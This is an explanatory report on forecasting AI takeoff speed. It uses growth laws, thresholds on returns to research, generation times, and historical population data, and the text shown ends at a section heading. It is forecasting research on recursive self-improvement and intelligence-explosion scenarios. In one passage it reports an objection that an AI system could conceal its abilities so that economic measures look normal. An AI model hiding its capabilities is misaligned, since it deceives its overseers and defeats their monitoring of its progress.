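# Forecasting the speed of AI takeoff from past feedback processes in economics, technology and biology

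## What takeoff speed means and why forecasters turn to the past

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the transition from AI systems that are roughly as useful in research as human experts to systems with far greater capabilities. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Published scenarios range from days to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. The range is wide partly because the main driver of a takeoff would be AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which has no close precedent. Forecasters therefore look to other processes in which progress fed further progress, such as the growth of the world economy, industrial research, falling technology costs and biological evolution.

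Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much warning people would get. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would let developers test systems slightly below human level and let governments prepare while they could see the change happening. In a fast takeoff, safety work would have to be ready in advance, without trial and error on the systems it was meant for.

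### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), gave the argument its first well-known form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that, more probably than not, someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The date was wrong, but his argument about what the machine would do once built does not depend on it.

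Good did not specify how much better each machine would have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. If the next improvement is only 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. If every generation improves by 10 per cent, capability doubles about every seven generations. If the percentage gain rises with each generation, each doubling takes fewer generations than the last. All three cases meet Good's condition that each machine designs a better one, but most people would call only the third an explosion.

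Takeoff speed also depends on generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to go round the loop and help produce the next. Suppose the gain stays at 10 per cent per generation, the first generation takes twelve months, and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. On paper, infinitely many generations then fit into ten years. Physical limits would intervene long before that. Still, progress can accelerate in calendar time even if the gain per generation doesn't grow.

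Later writers tried to fill the gap. The "proportionality thesis" of the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), listed in Cunningham's catalogue of the field's terms, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It fills the gap only by assumption. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) from Good's paragraph and turned the problem into a question about growth rates, asking how much additional cognitive work results from investing cognitive work in better algorithms or faster computers. This approach is more useful because the answer could be large or small and evidence can bear on it.

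Economists have since made the objection to Good precise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if an input that AI cannot replace limits the feedback loop. The blog Noahpinion similarly described the public argument of late 2026 as a race between ideas getting harder to find and AI getting better at finding them.

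*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls "recursive gain" positive when a system helps build a successor that is better at making the next improvement, either because the successor needs less work for a gain of similar size or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources. But progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, because more contributors work in parallel and shared methods and results spare them from repeating what others have done. Evidence that AI research is getting harder is therefore not enough to show that it will slow down.

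### When, whether and how fast

Discussions of takeoff often treat three questions as one: when AI will be able to do AI research, whether progress will then speed up by itself, and how fast it will go.

"Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues define one checkable milestone, "R&D automatability", as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ human researchers after that point because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

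Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or compute (the processing power that AI training and experiments use). If an AI company's progress speeds up while it is also buying more chips and hiring more staff, the speedup alone doesn't show whether the feedback loop would keep going with chips and staff held constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the loop to change as inputs run short, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin and then fade.

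They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger claim that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose definitions appear in Cunningham's catalogue, distinguish that case from one in which growth rates rise without bound but output stays finite at every date. Both would feel explosive to anyone living through them, and they can be hard to tell apart when fitted to the same few decades of data.

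Even if the answer to the other two questions is yes, the speed of takeoff remains open. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* illustrates this by supposing that in mid-2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a classic fast view, AI improving its own software reaches vastly superhuman ability within months, then takes months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow view, the loop also exists, but it needs robots and factories to automate the whole supply chain behind AI, so the transformation takes years. Sceptics think the same 2028 milestone would make research modestly faster, or would merely keep it from stagnating.

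All of these people have identical timelines but disagree about takeoff speed. The essay suggests that many people who worry little about extreme risks from AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to arrive very early, followed by a very slow transformation. Sources disagree about how timelines and takeoff speed are related. *Not all short timelines are created equal* says that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect later milestones, whereas *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.

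Some writers use "slow" for a takeoff that takes many years, and others use it for one without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than one with sudden jumps. Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Although the growth rate is constant, the year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

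### Definitions that someone could check

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Both endpoints are vague. *Not all short timelines are created equal* notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker form of it, so they count takeoff as starting earlier and give longer estimates of its duration.

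Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed in 2018 that doesn't require defining intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if this pattern fails.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of about 2.8 per cent a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19 per cent a year and a one-year doubling 100 per cent, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes growth several times faster than today's. Other economic thresholds are close to the lower figure. In Cunningham's catalogue, the economist William Nordhaus puts his "Singularity" at growth of 20 per cent a year, and Tom Davidson, who writes on AI and growth, puts "explosive growth" above 30 per cent.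 Those rates double output in about 3.8 and 2.6 years. Unlike Christiano's test, neither threshold describes the path by which the economy gets there.

Another merit of the test is that anyone can apply it to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) did so with estimates of gross world product, looking for any doubling in n years that had no earlier doubling within 4n years. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data for such dates are sparse, and AI Impacts is less sure of the older case. Finding only two exceptions in twelve thousand years gives limited support for expecting a slow takeoff, because the older one coincides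 with the beginning of agriculture, the kind of change to which people compare AI.

A more serious weakness of output as a measure is that a takeoff could happen without showing up in it. Astral Codex Ten reports two such objections from Yudkowsky. Regulation can keep useful products off the market while the AI behind them continues to improve, and an AI system that concealed its abilities would leave national accounts looking normal. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate how quickly AI improves as it approaches and surpasses human level from how quickly its effect on the world grows. In this report, takeoff speed means the speed of improvement in capabilities, starting from roughly human-level usefulness in research. Christiano's test measures the effect on the world and remains the better choice for questions about the economy.

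### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term in the 2000s as an extension of Good's argument. Its meaning has changed a good deal since. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that AI systems automating an AI company's research is a different process with different consequences. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI turns itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals.

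Good's argument does not depend on the narrow meaning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads him as describing a feedback process in technological development that could involve a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

People who accept the wider reading still set different thresholds for RSI, so they can agree on every fact about an AI company and disagree on whether RSI has begun there. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the term used for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement (they cite Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others), for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for fully autonomous development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic use it in the last sense, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor. Clark has since called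 this the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies shows a compounding speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues decline to use RSI as a technical term for this reason. This report uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean only that AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help more. The term applies regardless of how many people remain involved or whether growth accelerates. The report calls the acceleration "self-sustaining acceleration". Evidence that AI assists research therefore shows that the loop exists, but forecasters still have to find out how strong it is.

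### What the past can supply

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to learn from, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is about which one to use. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, looked to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Christiano relies on the many technologies that had slightly worse versions before they had good ones. Yudkowsky points to the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or does not have, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans.

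Forecasters look to each class of evidence for an exponent, a base rate, a limit or a direct measurement. The long record of world population and output should yield an exponent for how strongly growth responded as population and output rose. Research in other industries should yield one for the opposing drag as ideas get harder to find, and the history of software and AI algorithms should yield the nearest equivalents for AI itself. Technology cost curves offer exponents for how costs fall with experience. The record of sudden jumps gives a base rate, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes as extremely low for large jumps. Evolution, brains and human culture bear on the limits to how far and how abruptly ability can rise. Earlier programs that worked on themselves do too, since they show where such loops ran out of gains. Direct measurements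 have to come from inside AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

To use this evidence, a forecaster first defines the outcome, with a start and a finish that other people could check. The next step is to specify the feedback law, a quantitative rule for how a quantity's growth depends on its present level, which puts a number on the claim that "each improvement helps the next". The forecaster then estimates that number separately from each body of evidence and tests whether each estimate carries over to AI, since a pattern from farming societies or chip factories may depend on conditions that AI research lacks. Finally, the forecaster combines the estimates, giving more weight to those that did better on that test.

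## Writing the feedback loop as a growth law with a threshold

The simplest feedback law makes the growth of a quantity x depend on a power of its present level:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here dx/dt is the growth in x per unit of time, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly the level of x feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k x^(p−1). If p is exactly 1, that rate is constant, so x grows exponentially and every doubling takes equally long. If p is below 1, the rate falls as x rises, and x grows only as a power of time. With p = 1/2, for example, x rises roughly with the square of the elapsed time. If p is above 1, the rate rises with x, and growth is hyperbolic.

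Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, note that x needs a time of dx/(k x^p) to grow by a small amount dx. Adding up these times from the starting level x₀ to infinity gives

T = 1 / [(p − 1) k x₀^(p−1)]

The total is finite because the later steps get shorter quickly enough. Since k x₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, the time until blow-up is one divided by (p − 1) times that rate. A quantity initially growing at 10 per cent a year blows up in 10 years if p is 2, in 50 years if p is 1.2 and in 100 years if p is 1.1. Near the threshold, an error of 0.1 in measuring the exponent can therefore move the predicted date by 50 years.

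Forecasters usually observe doubling times rather than exponents. Under this law each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so each is about 7 per cent shorter than the last if p = 1.1 and about 7 per cent longer if p = 0.9.

### Research effort and ideas that get harder to find

Research needs a law with two more parts, because progress depends on how much work goes in and on how hard the remaining problems are. Most economic models of AI takeoff use one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

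dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. R is research effort, and k is again a constant for the pace. The exponent λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When A rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain falls by about β per cent.

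With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recounts Jones's explanation of why technology still grew steadily. In Jones's account, better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population kept technology growing.

The two exponents combine into the returns to research, r, which is how many times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Moving all the A terms to one side of Jones's law and integrating gives

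A^β = β k × (the sum over time of R^λ)

leaving out a starting term that soon stops mattering. If research effort has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the sum on the right grows in proportion to R^λ, and cumulative effort grows in proportion to R. So A grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β, and

r = λ/β

According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if efficiency quadruples. This calculation assumes that effort grows steadily. In a field with constant effort, cumulative effort doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles, and the same calculation gives 1/β instead of λ/β. A forecaster who took r from such a field would overstate it whenever λ is below 1.

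So far people have supplied R from outside. The loop closes when AI does the research. If an AI company has a fixed stock of compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets it run twice as much AI labour, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = (constant) × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the simple power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is to say when r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce and so multiplies the flow of discoveries by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both notations, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 his r is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.)

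*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes the same step for the whole economy. It shows that standard growth models based on research generally become explosive once people can accumulate labour by reinvesting output, as they could if AI substituted flexibly for workers. For AI research alone, whether r exceeds 1 is an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence as suggesting that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

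Ord points out that in a model of this kind, the AI systems doing the research become more numerous or faster but no more intelligent, so the model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI company could always put some of its effort into making the systems more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more effective.

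### Why r alone does not fix the speed

The threshold depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Two loops with the same r can therefore accelerate at quite different speeds. The table assumes that every loop's first doubling takes four months and that AI supplies all the research effort, in proportion to A.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Formal blow-up |
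|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 67 months | none |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 40 months | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 31 months |

Each blow-up date is the sum of a geometric series of doubling times. In the third row, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.933) months, or about 60. In the fourth row, the ratio is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, and the total is about 31 months. The returns to research are 1.2 in both rows.

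The last row breaks Jones's rule that λ is at most 1, and would require researchers to help one another more than they get in one another's way. The pair λ = 1 and β = 5/6 satisfies the rule, also gives r = 1.2, and blows up after about 37 months. With λ kept to at most 1, the spread in blow-up times is smaller but still close to two years.

With r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes about ten months. That loop still improves algorithms a thousandfold in five and a half years with no growth in outside inputs. The two loops with r = 1.2 reach a thousandfold improvement seven months apart, a much smaller gap than the one between their blow-up dates.

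The starting pace matters as much as the exponents, since halving the first doubling time halves every figure in the last two columns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore use three parameters besides r: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the diminishing returns to adding parallel labour, and the distance to the effective limits of software.

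### Loop gain when the loop has several links

In practice a gain in algorithmic efficiency does not turn into research effort one for one. Better algorithms first have to make AI more capable, and more capable AI then has to add to total research effort, to which people and experimental compute also contribute. Cunningham and colleagues describe each of these links by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The elasticities around the loop multiply, and dividing their product by the drag from harder ideas gives the loop gain:

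loop gain = (λ × a × b) / β = r × a × b

Here a is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, and b is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the loop gain is above 1. If AI labour is the only research input and grows in proportion to A, then a × b is 1 and the loop gain is r.

Suppose that r is 1.2 and a is 1, but AI does only part of the work, so 1 per cent more capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort (b is 0.5). The loop gain is then 0.6, and AI speeds up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If b later rises to 0.9, the loop gain rises to 1.08, which is above the threshold, even though the returns to research have not changed. A rough calibration that puts the present loop below the threshold, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, can therefore be right today but wrong a few model generations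 later.

The loop gain also explains the table. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power β × (loop gain − 1). Growth therefore speeds up when the loop gain is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, and a larger β makes the change per doubling larger.

This analysis holds only at one point, because the elasticities are local slopes and can change. If they fall far enough, the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent gain in that process's efficiency adds 0.5 per cent to overall efficiency. Once AI has cut the compute it needs tenfold, the process accounts for only 9 per cent of the remaining compute, so the same 1 per cent gain adds just 0.09 per cent. Overall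 efficiency has then risen 1.8-fold, and it can never more than double, however much that process improves. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If the code that runs a chip already achieves half of the chip's theoretical performance, research can at most double that performance.

Better algorithms may also require larger models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A represents algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A overtakes T, they add nothing until compute increases. In such a world, past data would show strong returns to algorithmic research because compute was growing, but those returns would vanish soon after compute stopped growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence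 explosion?* (2026) likewise says that limits on training data and on compute for experiments may slow software progress even after AI has expanded the research workforce.

Other loops can instead raise the total. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such an economic loop with feedback between research sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years. A forecaster who estimates only the software loop can therefore underestimate overall acceleration, though that acceleration would not be strictly self-sustaining if the extra compute came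 from outside the loop.

Ord draws a stronger conclusion from the fact that elasticities are local. Whether growth eventually blows up depends on the whole relation between level and growth, including at levels nobody has observed. An elasticity above 1 over some measured range is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against, but neither settles the question unless the forecaster assumes a particular formula for the rest of the curve. This matters less for takeoff speed, because a forecast of the next thousandfold improvement needs the elasticities only over that range.

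### Generation time

The equations so far set generation time to zero, so every improvement feeds back instantly. In reality someone has to find the improvement, test it, build it into a system and put the system to work on research.

Nuclear reactors are the standard illustration of such a threshold. In a chain reaction, splitting nuclei release neutrons, some of which split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. This k is unrelated to the constant k in the growth laws. The reaction dies out when the multiplication factor is below 1, stays steady at 1, and grows above 1.

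How fast the reaction grows depends on when the neutrons appear. More than 99 per cent are "prompt" neutrons, which leave the nucleus almost at once, and in a typical water-cooled reactor a generation of them lasts around a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron were prompt, a multiplication factor of 1.001 would increase the reaction more than 20,000-fold in one second. But for uranium-235 about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are "delayed", which means the fragments of the split nuclei emit them up to a minute or so later. At a factor of 1.001 the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, so it takes tens of seconds to double, which leaves time for control rods to move. Above a factor of about 1.0065 the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows too fast for the control rods to move in time.

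An AI research loop could have a similar mixture of fast and slow parts, and it could speed up sharply if the fast parts alone became sufficient. The comparison is limited because a constant multiplication factor above 1, with a constant generation time, gives exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant. A loop gain above 1 is a stronger condition because it makes the growth rate rise.

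Ord's main result is that hyperbolic growth never reaches infinity in finite time if generations arrive at fixed intervals. Under the continuous law dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, A reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, each adding the square of the current level, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. That holds for any rule that sets the size of the steps, because a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity.

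Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability goes to infinity by a fixed date, if and only if capability grows without bound over successive generations (passes round the loop) and the times for infinitely many generations add up to a finite total. The total is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, but infinite if the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, because those times shrink too slowly. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for example, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, work twice as fast on the next doubling and finish it in one year, then finish the next in half a year, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years.

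Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies capability by an astronomically growing factor, but there is no asymptote because the generation times shrink only as 1/n. In another, each generation adds less capability than the one before, but there is an asymptote because the generation times shrink very slightly faster than 1/n.

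Shrinking doubling times also don't prove that growth is approaching an asymptote. If each yearly generation brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. Ord considers growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity, though many readers would call the growth hyperbolic.

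Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote, even in continuous time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which might hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Such growth falls in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic in the continuous equations, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once generations take time.

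He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that organises its own work. But these loops cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would soon run out if the other parts didn't improve. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

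A floor on generation time makes a large difference early on. In the earlier example, each generation raises capability by 10 per cent, and generation time starts at twelve months and shrinks by a tenth each time, so capability formally reaches infinity at month 120. If no generation can be shorter than one month, the loop hits that floor after 24 generations, at about month 110, when capability has risen tenfold. By month 120 capability has risen about 23-fold, and from then on it doubles about every seven months.

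If each generation brings a constant percentage gain, Ord expects roughly this sequence: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration while AI shortens the generations, much faster exponential growth, and then a plateau as the remaining room for improvement runs out. Takeoff could still be fast, because even if AI only ran the human trajectory ten times faster, without changing its shape, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

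### Delay and a partly closed loop

Ord asks mainly where growth can end up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks at the moment when the loop starts to amplify itself, and adds the possibility that some of the gains get lost on the way round. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R_AI = χa/σ

The recursive gain a (different from the elasticity a above) is how strongly better AI research capability would raise later research productivity if nothing stood in the way. The "operational closure" χ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the successor system after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. The "frontier hardness" σ is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. When the overall feedback strength, which combines these three quantities, is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive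 development cycles. When it is below 1, the improvement's effects fade.

This is the loop gain in other symbols. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the proportional fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks. If capability is the logarithm of A in Jones's law and AI supplies all the research effort in proportion to A, then a equals λ, σ equals β, and with full closure R_AI equals r. The closure term is useful because it accounts for how much of the potential gain a laboratory puts to use. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a laboratory that uses 80 per cent of the potential gain has a reproduction number of 0.96, and one that uses 90 per cent has a reproduction number of 1.08.

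Closure can be high even when people are involved, as in a laboratory where human reviewers efficiently check and adopt AI-generated results. It is low in a fully autonomous system if the results fail evaluation or never get into the next model. Forecasters should therefore ask both what share of the work AI does and what share of AI-generated improvements ends up in successor systems.

However much research a laboratory does per month, a small improvement can't grow faster than at a rate of ln(R_AI)/τ, where R_AI is the reproduction number and τ is the time an improvement takes to return as greater research productivity. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an initial advantage takes at least ten months to double. With a delay of three months, it takes at least five. More compute or staff can bring a laboratory closer to the maximum rate, but raising that maximum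 requires a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number.

Burtsev's simulations assume a frontier that becomes infinitely hard at a fixed level of capability, a delay of six months, and arbitrary levels for AGI and superintelligence. Without feedback, he sets AGI 24 years away, and superintelligence follows 72 years later. With weak feedback, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AGI comes 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence 22 years earlier. When the feedback gain is six times as large, the number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, but the interval between AGI and superintelligence shrinks to about 12 years. When the gain is thirty times as large, the interval is less than half a year. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different regimes and had no data to fix them, so the dates are not evidence of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The runs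 make it plausible that modest differences in the strength of the loop could barely change when AGI arrives but greatly change the speed of progress afterwards.

They also show that a loop that has just crossed 1 looks like ordinary progress at first, so the slope of a capability curve is poor evidence about the loop even when spending has stayed constant.

The reproduction number sometimes needs to be calculated for a group of laboratories rather than for one. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each one's improvements contribute another 0.4 to the other's research through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of this kind goes from AGI to superintelligence faster than rival blocs that put more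 effort into research but share less.

### Errors in using the growth law

The most common mistake is to assume, as Good did when he wrote "unquestionably", that fully automating AI research is enough to cause an explosion, whatever the loop gain. A forecast shows this mistake when it gives a date for automation but no value for the returns to research.

Automation can be dangerous even when r is below 1, because progress can still speed up substantially before it slows. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year before automation, that automation suddenly multiplies research effort tenfold, and that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so that r is 0.8. Progress immediately becomes four times as fast, then gradually slows. The first five doublings take about 20 months instead of 60, and efficiency rises some 10,000-fold before the pace returns to one doubling a year.

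The choice of capability scale causes a subtler problem, because capability has no natural unit and an elasticity depends on the unit. If one index is the square of another, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is twice as large on the first index as on the second, and the elasticity of research effort to capability is half as large. The product is the same on both, which is why the loop gain is meaningful. A forecaster who takes one elasticity from a study that used the first index and the other from a study that used the second will get a loop gain that is wrong by a factor of two, and the error will not be visible in the result.

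The same problem affects claims that progress is accelerating. As Ord notes, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their playing strength has grown exponentially. Such a change of scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether the curve has a vertical asymptote, because the logarithm of something that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

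Some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack skills that the test leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility, that only the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms accelerate, while the broad ones that matter to the economy improve much more slowly.

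A blow-up date marks a point by which the equation must have stopped being true. It is not a forecast that anything will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes that would happen. The equation may fit well over several orders of magnitude and then fail because generation times can't get any shorter, or because data, hardware or room for improvement runs out. A forecast is easier to check if it states when a quantity will have grown by a finite factor, such as a thousand, and how long the last doubling before that point would take. If that doubling is much shorter than the time needed to train a model, the forecaster has to explain how each training run could deliver several doublings, or how the feedback loop could continue without a training run.

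## Using the long history of population and economic output

The longest record of progress feeding further progress is human history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assembled estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 per cent a year from then until AD 1, 0.07 per cent from AD 1 to 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. An exponential curve can't fit these estimates, because exponential growth has a constant rate.

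The usual explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas and better ideas support more people. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without making it less useful to anyone else. A population twice as large has about twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can use each invention without having to invent it again. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so better ploughs and crops led mainly to more people and did much less to make each person richer.

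### From people to ideas and back

Kremer wrote the loop as two equations. In the first, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to population N:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Here g is research productivity per person, which he takes to be the same in a large population as in a small one. The second comes from the fixed supply of land. If output is A N^α, with α below 1, each extra person lowers income per head, so population stops growing once income has fallen to subsistence. N is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The quantity 1−α is land's share of output, and Kremer's generous estimate of it is one third. On that estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Together the two equations give

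(dN/dt)/N = [g/(1−α)] N

This is the power law of the previous section with p = 2, so the growth rate doubles whenever population does.

The data fit this surprisingly well. Across 37 periods, an extra billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line had almost zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires. When Kremer estimated the power of N on the right-hand side from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sample and the weighting, though he advised treating these estimates with caution.

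The equation assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, but growth can accelerate even if they do. If they get harder to find at the rate β of the previous section, the growth rate of population becomes proportional to N^(1 − β(1−α)). With land's share at one third, growth still accelerates as long as β is below 3, because each 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%. A software loop lacks this multiplied response, so it accelerates only if β is below λ, which is at most 1. Ideas could therefore have been getting harder to find fast enough to keep a software loop from accelerating while human population growth continued to accelerate. This makes the long record weak evidence that returns to research exceed 1 in AI, however well the equation fits it.

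A closed loop also does not have to produce a blow-up. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the demographer Ronald Lee had earlier linked population and technology by a slightly different formula that gives only doubly exponential growth.

### Regions that rising seas cut off

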